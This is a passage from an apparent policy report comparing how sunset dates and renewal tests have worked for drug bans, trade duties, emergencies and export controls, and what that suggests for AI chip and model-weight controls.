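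A single standard of proof for renewal would be too strict for the control on weights or too lax for the chip control and the reporting duty. In the earlier illustrative figures, a lapse in the control on weights did ten times as much harm as keeping it when it was no longer warranted, so the body should renew it if there is more than a 9% chance that it is still warranted. The ratio was 0.5 for the chip control and 0.25 for the reporting duty, so the chance would have to exceed 67% and 80% respectively.

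Governments have tried very different tests, and four systems have records long enough to compare.

| System | Term | What renewal takes | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US temporary drug bans | Two years, plus one | Pending proceedings for a permanent ban | 34 of 37 substances became permanently banned |
| UK temporary drug orders | 12 months | Expert advice, a new order and Parliament's approval | Ministers remade two of the first five; the advisers recommended permanent control for all five |
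| US anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties | Five years | Findings by two agencies | The agencies kept 385 of 669 |
| US national emergencies | One year | A notice from the president | About 590 renewals of emergencies still in force; five lapses |

The rates are not directly comparable because the systems count different decisions. In the drug systems, the main decision is whether to make a temporary ban permanent. For duties and emergencies, it is whether to continue them for another term.

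### Evidence about a world without the control

Britain's advisory council asked to extend the order on the methylphenidate group for another year. Police in Edinburgh had reported fewer infections, hospital admissions and discarded needles since the order began, but a national request for information had produced no conclusive sign that the drugs were in widespread use. The minister told Parliament in July 2016 that the council would use the extra time to study festival data, deaths and reports from an early warning system (Hansard (2016)). In March 2017 the council recommended permanent control.

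That was a real search for new evidence, but any successful control makes such evidence hard to interpret. Low use might mean that the ban had worked or that few people had ever wanted the drugs. Several years without an AI-assisted attack could likewise support either keeping a control or dropping it.

American trade law has a good test for renewal. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that foreign companies sell at unfairly low prices, and a countervailing duty does the same for subsidised goods. According to *Sunset Reviews*, from the US International Trade Commission (USITC), the government must revoke such a duty after five years unless the Commerce Department finds that the dumping or subsidy would probably continue or recur without it, and the USITC finds that American industry would probably be injured again. Both agencies have to predict what would happen without the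 duty, so five years without harm while it was in force does not by itself decide the outcome. For an AI control, the equivalent evidence would include whether equally capable models are already available abroad and what developers say they would release if the control ended.

A renewal date can also pass without anyone reconsidering the danger. On 11 June 2026 Britain placed seven orphines, a type of synthetic opioid linked to more than 15 deaths, under its first temporary order in a decade. According to the Home Office's *Circular 002/2026* (2026), ministers had already accepted advice to ban them permanently. In Hansard's *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Temporary Class Drug) Order 2026* (2026), the minister describes the one-year limit as a reason to pass the permanent law in time. This is a sensible use of a deadline, but it tests how quickly the legislature can act more than whether the ban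 is justified.

### An assessor who can refuse

A permanent American drug ban requires a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department, and if the department recommends against control, the DEA cannot impose one. This requirement has mattered at least occasionally. In September 2003 the DEA proposed permanent bans on three substances it had temporarily banned a year earlier. In March 2004 it made two of the bans permanent and released the third substance, TFMPP. It had also let the bans on two fentanyl relatives expire in 1986 while extending those on the six others in the same order. These three are the only ones of the 37 substances that were not permanently controlled.

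One of the other 34 drugs, beta-hydroxy-3-methylfentanyl, was unbanned for 224 days between its temporary and permanent bans. The temporary ban ended on 29 May 1987, the day the DEA permanently banned six closely related drugs. The DEA had proposed the permanent ban on this drug in November 1986, so the gap looks like a mistaken lapse of the same kind as the one with the tritium targets.

The trade reviews give better evidence on what makes a renewal hard, because the procedure depends on who responds. If no American producer asks to keep a duty, Commerce revokes it without further analysis. If American producers respond adequately and the foreign side does not, the USITC usually runs an expedited review. If both respond adequately, it runs a full review. The USITC's *Five-Year ("Sunset") Review Status* (2008) gives the outcomes from July 1998 to September 2008.

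| Type of review | Decided | Duties kept |
|---|---|---|
| No American producer responded | 126 | 0 |
| Expedited | 118 | 113 (96%) |
| Full | 425 | 272 (64%) |
| Total | 669 | 385 (58%) |

Full reviews were far more likely than expedited ones to end duties. Opposition from foreign producers may have caused some of the difference, since they can supply facts that an agency would not find alone. They also have more reason to pay for lawyers when they expect to win, so the weakest duties may attract the most opposition. The agencies often decided duties on one product from several countries together, so the totals overstate the number of independent decisions.

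The second agency made a large difference. In the expedited and full reviews, the USITC ended 145 duties by finding that injury was unlikely to recur, while Commerce ended only eight by finding that dumping or subsidies were unlikely to recur. The two agencies answer different questions, so this does not prove that Commerce was lenient. But if renewal had depended on Commerce alone, nearly all of those 145 duties would have continued. For an AI control, the agency that issues licences could judge whether the rule is enforceable, and a separate technical institute could judge whether the listed capability is still rare and dangerous.

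The simplest filter was to require somebody to ask for renewal, which removed almost a fifth of the duties without a hearing. This works for tariffs because the American producers who benefit have a commercial reason to respond. A ban on exporting a dangerous model protects the public, and no company may find it worthwhile to respond. Silence is then weak evidence that the control is unwarranted, so a named government department should be required to respond when the control comes up for renewal.

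Trade law also keeps a duty in force until the agencies finish their review, so a slow review does not cause a lapse. The United States imposed duties on steel wire strand from China in mid-2010. The first continuation took effect in October 2015 and the second in May 2021, each more than five years after the previous decision, and a third review began in 2026 (USITC). A control can therefore stay in place for well over a decade even when the test for renewal is demanding.

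### When the legislature can lift the cap

In February 2018 the DEA used a temporary order to ban a whole class of fentanyl-related substances, defined by their chemical structure. Until then it had banned such drugs by name. The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020, but Congress extended it that day to May 2021, according to the Federal Register. *Why Would the Temporary Class-Wide Fentanyl Bans Ever Expire?*, an article in Filter, a magazine critical of the ban, reports that Congress extended the ban seven times in 2021 and 2022 alone.

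Congress had alternatives to keeping the class ban. In *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), Congress's auditors at GAO described what would happen if the order expired, including that the DEA could ban particular substances one at a time. Congress kept the class ban, and the HALT Fentanyl Act made it permanent in July 2025, almost seven and a half years after it began as a two-year order.

Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports that the DEA never sought a permanent order for the class, and that nobody asked the Food and Drug Administration for the eight-factor analysis, the usual scientific assessment. The drug statute's three-year cap bound the DEA, but Congress had every right to override it. When a legislature extends a control directly, however, it can also skip the assessment that the agency would have needed.

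There was a serious argument for the broad ban. When governments ban one synthetic opioid, chemists can alter the molecule slightly and sell the result, as the British minister noted in defending a generic definition for orphines. A class ban covers the new version in advance, but it also covers substances that nobody has made and so nobody can test. An AI listing defined by capability or computing power has the same strength and weakness, because it applies to models that do not exist yet. At renewal, the assessor could take a sample of the models that the listing caught during the term and check whether most of them could do what the drafters feared.

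### One signature a year

Of the four systems, the American law on national emergencies has the easiest test, and its one-year term is no longer than that of the British drug orders. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976 after a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, the oldest from 1933, according to the journalist Becky Little. The act ended all four. An emergency now ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

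The president can renew a national emergency without consulting an assessor or presenting evidence. The September 2024 notice continuing the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave its reason in one clause: "Because the terrorist threat continues" (US Code). On 24 March 2026 the president renewed four emergencies, concerning South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and the US trade deficit.

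The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the status of each emergency up to June 2026. At one renewal a year, the emergencies still in force have been renewed about 590 times in total, including 46 times for the oldest, declared during the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979. Another emergency, declared in August 2001 to keep the export control regulations in force, was still being renewed in 2025, although the Export Control Reform Act had given most of those controls a permanent basis in 2018.

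Only five emergencies seem to have ended because no president renewed them. One was the swine flu emergency of 2009, and in at least two others the government had already lifted the restrictions or declared a replacement. A sixth, on Iranian oil, lapsed for two months in 2018 because President Obama had renewed it early, in January 2017, and the next renewal did not come until March 2018. Presidents have renewed it every year since.

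Congress can also end an emergency, as it did for COVID-19 in April 2023, but it needs two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the resolution. In 2019, majorities in both houses voted to end the emergency at the southern border, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

Publishing a reason has done little here because the law does not specify what the reason must address. A drafter can require officials to answer set questions in the notice: what has changed since the last decision, what would probably happen if the control ended, and who disagreed. Officials can still write empty answers, but a journalist or a court can compare them with last year's.

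### Whether a high renewal rate is a bad sign

People who defend these systems can reply that most renewals succeed because most of the controls are sound. The arithmetic allows for this. With p as the chance that a control is warranted, and a and r as the chances that the body renews a warranted and an unwarranted one, the overall renewal rate is

pa + (1 − p)r

A renewal rate alone doesn't show how well a body reviews its controls. A body that renews 92% of them might have made no mistakes, keeping the 92% that were warranted and dropping the rest. It would have the same rate if only half were warranted and officials renewed 92% of both the warranted and unwarranted controls without reviewing them.

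The drug record fits the favourable reading fairly well. Officials issue a temporary ban after people have begun to abuse a substance, so p is high from the start, and a permanent ban usually required a fuller assessment by a second department. That assessment is the best reason to trust the 92% rate, but the reason is somewhat weaker because Congress permanently banned several of the temporarily controlled substances by statute in 2012. The fentanyl class ban may also have been right, but its eight or more extensions add little support because none depended on an assessment of the class.

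The emergencies are also easier to defend than the number of renewals suggests, because presidents have revoked about 30 of them outright. If a president revokes the emergencies that no longer seem necessary, those left at the anniversary will be the ones the president wants to keep, and nearly all will be renewed. Goitein (2025), a critic of emergency powers, concedes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that there was surprisingly little abuse before 2019, apart from declarations under the main economic sanctions law. That exception is large, since most of the emergencies rest on that law. And if presidents end emergencies by revoking them, the sunset date has very little effect, because they could revoke an indefinite emergency just as easily.

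An outsider can judge a renewal process better by whether decisions change when the facts do than by the renewal rate. They could check how often the body narrowed a control or reset its threshold at renewal, and how often it followed an assessor's advice against renewing. A body that has renewed 50 AI listings without changing any number in them, while training efficiency improves severalfold a year, has probably not been examining them.

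## How each default has failed in practice

A security programme lapsed because its authority expired by default, although almost nobody in Congress wanted it to end. Limits on computer exports, which continued by default, stayed in force so long that ordinary desktop computers exceeded them.

### The chemical security programme

In 2007 the United States began regulating security at high-risk chemical sites through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). Sites had to report to the Department of Homeland Security if they held a threshold quantity of any of more than 300 chemicals. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran the programme. If the agency judged a site high-risk, the owner had to write a security plan, carry it out and admit inspectors. Congress gave the programme an end date and renewed it several times.

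The last renewal expired on 27 July 2023. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. The Senate could pass the bill in time only by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The Senate normally needs far less than unanimity to pass a law, but when a bill arrives days before a deadline, one senator can block it, just as one member can block a renewal at Wassenaar.

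According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, the agency had been making about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found security gaps, and checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist. When the program's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023, CISA could no longer inspect the 3,200 high-risk sites, make new sites report their chemicals, or enforce existing security plans. At the earlier rates, it would have made about 6,400 more inspections and checked about 360,000 more names by December 2026.

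The sites could keep their guards and fences voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, they could also drop security measures they found unnecessary or too expensive, unless another federal rule required them. The sites had no substitute for the watchlist checks, because private companies cannot search the list. The agency closed the online portal for the checks and could no longer confirm the credentials of people it had already cleared.

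CISA (2023) estimated that in the first four months, sites had to decide whether to admit about 36,000 employees without checking them for terrorist ties. The agency argued that it would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist among them, but its own figures support this less strongly. The checks had identified a little more than 10 people with possible terrorist ties since late 2015, or about one every nine months. At a steady rate, the chance of at least one case in any four months was a little over a third. A single such person could do enormous damage, and the chance was probably higher by 2023 because the checks had grown to cover more sites.

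The programme had not returned when GAO published *Chemical Security* in September 2026. Officials and companies told the auditors that losing the watchlist checks was the most significant problem since the lapse. In May 2026 the agency was still exploring whether it could restart the checks under its other powers. GAO describes a vulnerability, which is weaker evidence of harm than an attack the programme would have stopped.

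The lapse would also be slow to repair, because the agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and a renewed programme would have to start by hiring and training people. The lapse may not have caused these cuts, which came well after it, when the agency was losing staff elsewhere too. But the government would have found it harder to dismiss inspectors whom a law still required. A drafter estimating L, the loss from a mistaken lapse, should include the time needed to rebuild the staff as well as to pass a new law.

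### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency but is a separate measure. It protects companies from legal claims, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The act restricts nobody, so its lapse removed a protection. Otherwise, it closely resembles the chemical case, with a sunset date, wide support in both parties and one well-placed opponent.

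*Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (DWT, 2026) gives the dates of both lapses, and *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) gives the date the president signed the latest temporary funding law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The act expires after ten years, as a government shutdown begins |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renews it until 30 January 2026 |
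| 30 January 2026 | It lapses again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress renews it until 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Congress renews it until 11 December 2026 |

The opponent was again Senator Paul, who by then chaired the Senate committee responsible for the act. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul will support a long renewal only if it is amended to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed extending the act to 2035 and accuses Paul of confusing the act with the agency. A House committee unanimously approved a separate extension to 2035, but the full House had not taken it up by October 2026.

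The act has therefore survived through extensions attached to spending bills. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the House only narrowly passed the package containing the next extension, because Democrats objected to its funding for immigration enforcement. Whether companies could safely warn each other about hackers depended on that unrelated dispute.

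The damage seems to have been modest. Two weeks into the first lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported that companies were sharing more slowly because they were asking their lawyers about individual disclosures. Some large security companies promised to keep sharing as before. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share this information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. These are impressions from people in the industry, who want the act renewed, and nobody seems to have counted the warnings sent before and after.

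Congress also repaired part of the damage afterwards. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. This protects companies that shared information during the gap, but it doesn't help a company that never received a warning because the sender's lawyers were still considering it.

The short renewals have also left the text as Congress wrote it in 2015. Daniel wants new AI-related definitions, including one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He suggested a medium-term renewal to give legislators time to write these definitions. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that in November 2026 banks, utilities and other industries instead asked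 Congress to extend the law through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

### A law that expired while its controls continued

The Export Administration Act of 1979 was the legal basis for US controls on dual-use exports, and it expired for the last time on 20 August 2001. BIS went on granting and refusing licences as usual because, three days earlier, President George W. Bush had ordered the regulations to continue under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents control over foreign transactions in a national emergency.

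The order followed an established practice. Apart from one ten-month renewal, presidents used emergency powers to maintain the export controls for nearly 24 years, from 1994 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). The emergency law requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and when the 1979 act first expired, in 1990, the president named the expiry itself as the threat.

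The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes how the lapse still weakened enforcement. BIS's agents lost their police powers and had to be sworn in as special deputy US marshals to investigate exporters. The emergency law did not explicitly protect the confidential information in licence applications. The maximum civil fine for breaking a national security control had been $100,000 under the act, but was $11,000 under the emergency law until March 2006. Congress raised it to $50,000 that month and to $250,000 in October 2007, which was higher than before the lapse.

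On 6 September 2001 the Senate voted 85 to 14 for a new law. House committees attached dozens of amendments to their version, and it never reached a vote of the full House. One obstacle was a clause to lift controls on products sold in large volumes, because some members thought it would free sensitive goods.

The emergency powers probably prolonged the deadlock, because the negotiators lost so little by failing to agree. Security officials kept their controls, and exporters who wanted looser rules gained nothing from the expiry. Congress finally replaced the act in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, which has no sunset date.

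A drafter who adds a sunset date should therefore check whether another law would keep the control going. If so, the date is less risky, but there is also less pressure to decide whether to renew the control. No other law could continue the chemical programme, because emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners and could not be used to send inspectors into American factories. For AI, a president could probably use those powers to continue an expired control on chip exports, but not a duty on American developers to report what they train.

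### Britain's plan to let thousands of laws expire

When Britain left the European Union, it kept most EU-derived rules in force as "retained EU law". In September 2022 the government introduced a bill to end most of them on 31 December 2023 unless ministers acted to save them. Acts of Parliament were exempt, and ministers could postpone the date to June 2026 for particular rules.

The government did not know how many laws it was about to repeal. Its public catalogue listed 2,417 in June 2022, more than 3,700 in January 2023 and about 4,800 by May. Between the bill's introduction and the sunset date, officials would have had to decide on more than 70 laws a week while still searching for others, and any they missed would have expired without review.

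On 10 May 2023 the business secretary, Kemi Badenoch, abandoned the general sunset. She told Parliament that automatic expiry risked legal uncertainty, and that departments were concentrating on which laws to preserve instead of how to improve them. The final act, passed in June, named just under 600 laws to repeal at the end of the year, many of them already redundant, and left the rest in force.

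The reversal prevented any mistaken lapses, so the case is a near miss. But it shows that a mass expiry can do harm before the date arrives, because the work of avoiding accidental lapses can crowd out the review the date was meant to prompt. The search for laws was useful in itself, and the bill probably sped it up.

A control list is easier to expire safely because it already itemizes the controls that would end. But related rules can be far from the entry they affect. Wassenaar's encryption limit and its validity note, for example, were more than a hundred pages apart. Before setting a sunset date, a drafter should know everything that would end on it.

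### Computer limits that desktops overtook

From the 1990s, American export rules restricted computers according to their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The strictest general limit covered about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service, it rose from 2,000 MTOPS in 1995 to 190,000 in January 2002. Until August 2000, the figures below applied to military buyers, and civilian buyers had a higher limit.

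| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The government left the limit unchanged for almost four years, then raised it five times in 30 months. These irregular increases averaged out to roughly a doubling every year over the whole period.

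At the end of that long pause, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the 2,000 limit. Apple's advertisement showed it surrounded by tanks. The government had already announced a higher limit in July 1999, but a 1997 law required it to report each increase to Congress and then wait 180 days. For several months, the old limit therefore still applied to a computer on sale in ordinary shops.

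Computer hardware accounted for more than 11,000 licence applications in 1993, or 42% of the total. By 2003 the number had fallen to 14. Some of the early applications surely concerned machines that mattered at the time, so the drop overstates how many were pointless. Still, it shows how much work a single numerical threshold can create for exporters and officials, and how much of that work disappears when the threshold changes.

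Raising the limit did not satisfy critics concerned about security. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective, partly because a buyer could link many smaller computers to match one that needed a licence. On that view, the limit restricted ordinary trade without stopping a determined buyer, and no new value would have fixed both problems.

In April 2006 the United States replaced its measure of computer performance. The new measure counts calculations on long numbers and adjusts for the type of processor. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, the unit the new measure uses. Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) raised the limit from 8.0 to 12.5, almost 17 times the 2006 limit.

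Officials left the computer threshold unchanged for nearly four years, even though the quantity was easy to measure, the trend was rapid and well known, and the industry complained loudly. AI thresholds could go out of date in the same way, whether they need to rise or fall.

### Satellites on the munitions list

The Commerce Department took over the licensing of commercial communications satellites in late 1996. Two years later, a congressional committee under Christopher Cox found that American manufacturers had improperly given China missile-related information while analysing failed launches. Congress responded by passing a statute that returned the satellites to the State Department's munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. The president could take other items off the list, but removing satellites now required an act of Congress.

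Manufacturers soon complained of delays and lost sales. According to industry figures, the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from a little over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% a decade later, and some other estimates show a steeper fall. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, companies blamed the munitions rules for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006.

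The size of the effect is hard to establish. The companies estimated their own losses and had an interest in looser rules. The telecommunications boom ended around 2001, which removed much of the demand for satellites, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. Buyers worldwide order only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so one or two contracts can shift a country's share by five or ten percentage points.

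There is better evidence that foreign customers deliberately avoided American parts. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that purchasing managers at Daimler Chrysler Aerospace were told to rely less on American components because of delays. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space sold a satellite that was advertised as free of parts covered by the munitions rules and that China could launch on its own rockets. The rules therefore led American suppliers to lose some orders, whatever share of the total decline the rules caused.

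In 2009 Congress ordered a study of the risks of removing satellites from the munitions list. The Defense and State Departments reported in April 2012 that most commercial communications satellites could be removed without harming national security. In January 2013 Congress restored the executive branch's power to move them, and the change took effect in November 2014, more than 15 years after satellites were transferred to the list. Exports to China, the original reason for the control, remained banned.

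The listing wrongly remained in force for at least 31 months, counting from the 2012 report. The error may have lasted much longer, since the departments might well have reached the same conclusion in 2005 if anyone had required them to review the listing. The 1998 statute set no review date, and the officials who handled the licences had no power to end the listing.

### Remedies that officials did not have to use

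Congress had foreseen the trouble with performance limits. The 1979 act allowed the Commerce Department to raise them every year, so that products would drop off the list as they became obsolete. If another department objected, Commerce could keep the item on the list. If Commerce had raised the 2,000 limit by half each year from 1995, the limit would have passed 10,000 by late 1999, well above the 6,500 that officials chose that summer.

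But the 1979 act only said that the regulations "may" provide for yearly increases. The computer limits changed through separate decisions instead, and the reporting law of 1997 made each increase slower. The clause disappeared when Congress repealed the act in August 2018, as U.S. Code (2020) records.

The same act contained a stronger remedy for products that foreigners could buy elsewhere. If Commerce found a comparable item available abroad in sufficient quantity, it had to release the American one from control, unless the president decided that doing so would harm national security. This remedy depended on having staff to make the findings, and Congress created an office to collect the evidence. By 2010 that office no longer existed, and another part of BIS had taken over its task.

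In December 2007 a commission advising the Commerce Department recommended that outside experts conduct a yearly "sunset" review of the technologies on the list. BIS set up a new advisory committee and planned to review a third of the list each year. Entries would stay on the list if nobody acted, so an idea for default expiry had become a review clause.

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, urged a yearly sunset for unilateral export controls in *Beyond "Fortress America"*, but the government did not adopt one. President Obama announced a broad review of export controls in August 2009, and the resulting plan mainly aimed for a single control list and a single licensing agency. Officials moved many less sensitive parts from the munitions list to the Commerce list but set no general sunset date for entries already on the Commerce list.

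The one-year term of the 0Y521 series is the closest thing to the council's rule, but it did not affect the old unilateral entries that had worried the council. It is unclear whether the report influenced BIS's choice.

Renewing every entry each year would have been a lot of work, and the chemical programme shows what can happen when a deadline falls at a bad time. Five-year terms, staggered so that a fifth of the entries came up for renewal each year, would have solved much of this, but the government did not try them either.

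### Lists that do get revised

Defenders of indefinite listings can reply that lists can be corrected without sunset dates. Wassenaar members, for example, revised their lists every year from 1996 until the pandemic. Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) changed 42 entries on the US list, added one and removed one to match one year of Wassenaar decisions. The following year's rule changed 58 and added two. With about 500 entries in all, the yearly revision rates were roughly 8% and 12%.

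Some of the revisions were real corrections. In 2016 the members stopped controlling certain seals and gaskets because testing showed that their fluorine content did not give them the heat and chemical resistance that had justified the control. They also dropped controls on hydraulic fluids that manufacturers were phasing out. In 2015 BIS removed an entire entry for software that was "no longer in use and not of national security concern".

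The process worked at its best for semiconductor etching equipment. BIS investigated foreign supply and found equivalent machines in China. In May 2015 it allowed exports to civilian customers without individual licences, and that December Wassenaar's members agreed to drop the control. The United States made the change to its own list in September 2016, 16 months after BIS first relaxed the rule.

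However, the totals overstate how much of the list the members reviewed. Many of the changes in 2016 only added quotation marks around a defined term such as "laser", and 27 of the entries revised in 2015 were revised again in 2016. Members often update entries in busy fields such as electronics, but an entry that no company complains about can go unread for many years.

Even a successful complaint may take years. In May 2009 BIS lifted some licence requirements on sales of thermal cameras, of the kind firefighters use, to 36 allied countries. One industry source told the Congressional Research Service's informant that it had taken three years to interest BIS and another three to get the departments to agree.

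The reply therefore holds for only some lists. Persistence works tolerably well when a body meets every year, companies lose money from outdated entries, and the officials who see the problem can change the text. An agency can also drop a persistent control quickly if its leaders want to, as BIS did in May 2025 when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Satellite manufacturers were angry too, but no official could act on their complaints. In the model of the two mistakes, the chance of removing an unwarranted control (*d*) can be high for a Wassenaar entry on etching machines and close to zero for a listing fixed by statute.

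### Warning signs

A mistaken lapse becomes more likely when renewal has no bill of its own, because supporters then have to win an argument about spending or immigration before anyone votes on the control. Another bad sign is when renewal terms shrink from years to weeks, which means the parties have stopped negotiating about the substance and are only trying to delay the deadline. A single committee chair or objector with an unrelated demand is also a bad sign, however large the majority for renewal.

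Agency staff often notice the effects of an approaching sunset date before legislators do. Inspectors start to leave, the agency stops planning visits beyond the date, and law firms advise clients to find another legal basis for their activities. A department that cannot list exactly which duties, databases and powers would end on that date is not ready for it, as the British government discovered with eight months left.

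The clearest sign that a control has been kept too long is that ordinary products cross its limit. An AI threshold has reached that point when a hobbyist's model needs the same licence as a frontier one, although if the hobbyist's model is dangerous, the right response may be to change the control's description. When foreign buyers ask for goods without any controlled parts, it is a sign that the control is becoming less effective at restricting them, as well as costing sales.

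A very low refusal rate is worth examining but proves little on its own. BIS refused only 177 of the 21,213 applications it reviewed in fiscal year 2008, but the licence requirement may have kept the worst buyers from applying. It is more worrying when officials approve nearly every application and cannot name a recent case in which the listing changed what happened.

The procedure for loosening a control can be the earliest sign that the control may fail, because anyone can read the procedure on the day the law passes. Under the 1997 computer law, officials had to report to Congress and wait six months before raising the limit, while the computers it covered kept getting faster.

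## AI controls in force and proposed, sorted by their default

Most AI controls that governments have adopted since 2024 persist by default. Sunset dates in AI policy mostly apply to measures that hold a control back, such as suspensions, waivers and proposed bars on state laws, so the control returns when the measure expires.

| Measure in force or on the books | What it covers | Sunset date | Who must act | If nobody acts |
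|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to chips, November 2026 | Advanced chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and chip exports to five more countries | None given | BIS, to change or remove it | The control stays |
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips worldwide, and the weights of some closed models | None | BIS, to remove it | It stayed on the books until BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
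| China's interim registration duty, October 2026 | Exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI | None; it ends when a revised catalogue takes effect | The commerce and science ministries | Registration continues |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ threshold | Safety duties for developers of the largest general-purpose models | None | The European Commission, to change the number | The number and the duties stay |
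| California's SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports, above 10²⁶ | None | The state legislature | The duties stay |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | None | The state legislature | The duties stay |
| Suspension of the US affiliates rule | Relief for companies owned by blacklisted ones | 10 January 2027 | BIS, to extend the relief | The control takes effect |

### Renting chips abroad

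The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent time on the same chips in a data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. That exemption had no end date and lasted almost 18 years, while cloud computing grew from a novelty into a common way to train AI models.

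BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the exemption on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

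Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. If chips were twice as fast, 380 would be enough, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve.

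The rule's statement of dates gives no end date for the control, though the rule does set other deadlines. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, and the public has until 19 January to comment. "Interim final rule" means that BIS put the rule into force before reading the comments, and the rule continues even if BIS never publishes a final version.

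The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary includes no matching procedure for removing a country. BIS could remove one by amending the rule, but adding a country looks easier, so the list could grow over time without shrinking.

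BIS may also be unable to loosen the rule alone. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The officials who process the licences would be the first to notice that the control had become pointless, but they may have to persuade both bodies before loosening it.

Still, American chip controls have moved in both directions without sunset dates. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The stricter rule on remote access followed ten months later. Morrison Foerster describes the trend since 2022 as expansion "in fits and starts". Because one agency can rewrite the text whenever the administration wants, the chance of removing an unwarranted control (*d* in the model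 of the two mistakes) is clearly above zero, but exporters cannot know when a change will come.

### Eighteen months on the books without enforcement

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. It also created ECCN 4E091, an entry for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

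The entry did not cover published weights, and the administration said that closed models weaker than the best open ones would also be exempt. The second exemption is close to what a control on weights needs, because it would release a model once the public could download one as good, without a vote to remove it. It is unclear how officials would have compared the models, and they never had to do so.

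In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would write a replacement. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule rescinded it. According to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear during those 18 months which parts were still valid, because some had only codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. The announcement was also weaker than a repeal because BIS could withdraw it, so a company with a model above the threshold had to decide whether to rely on the announcement or comply with the rule anyway.

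A one-year sunset date would have removed the text on 15 January 2026, ten months sooner, but a simple expiry would also have caused problems. The worldwide licence requirement had replaced older requirements for particular groups of countries, and BIS had to restore those when it removed the new one. BIS also chose to keep the rule's licence exception for companies that have chips made abroad and the worldwide reach of a provision on foreign-made products. If the whole rule had expired, both would have ended, and the older requirements would have returned only if the drafters had provided for that.

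### A control on two named models

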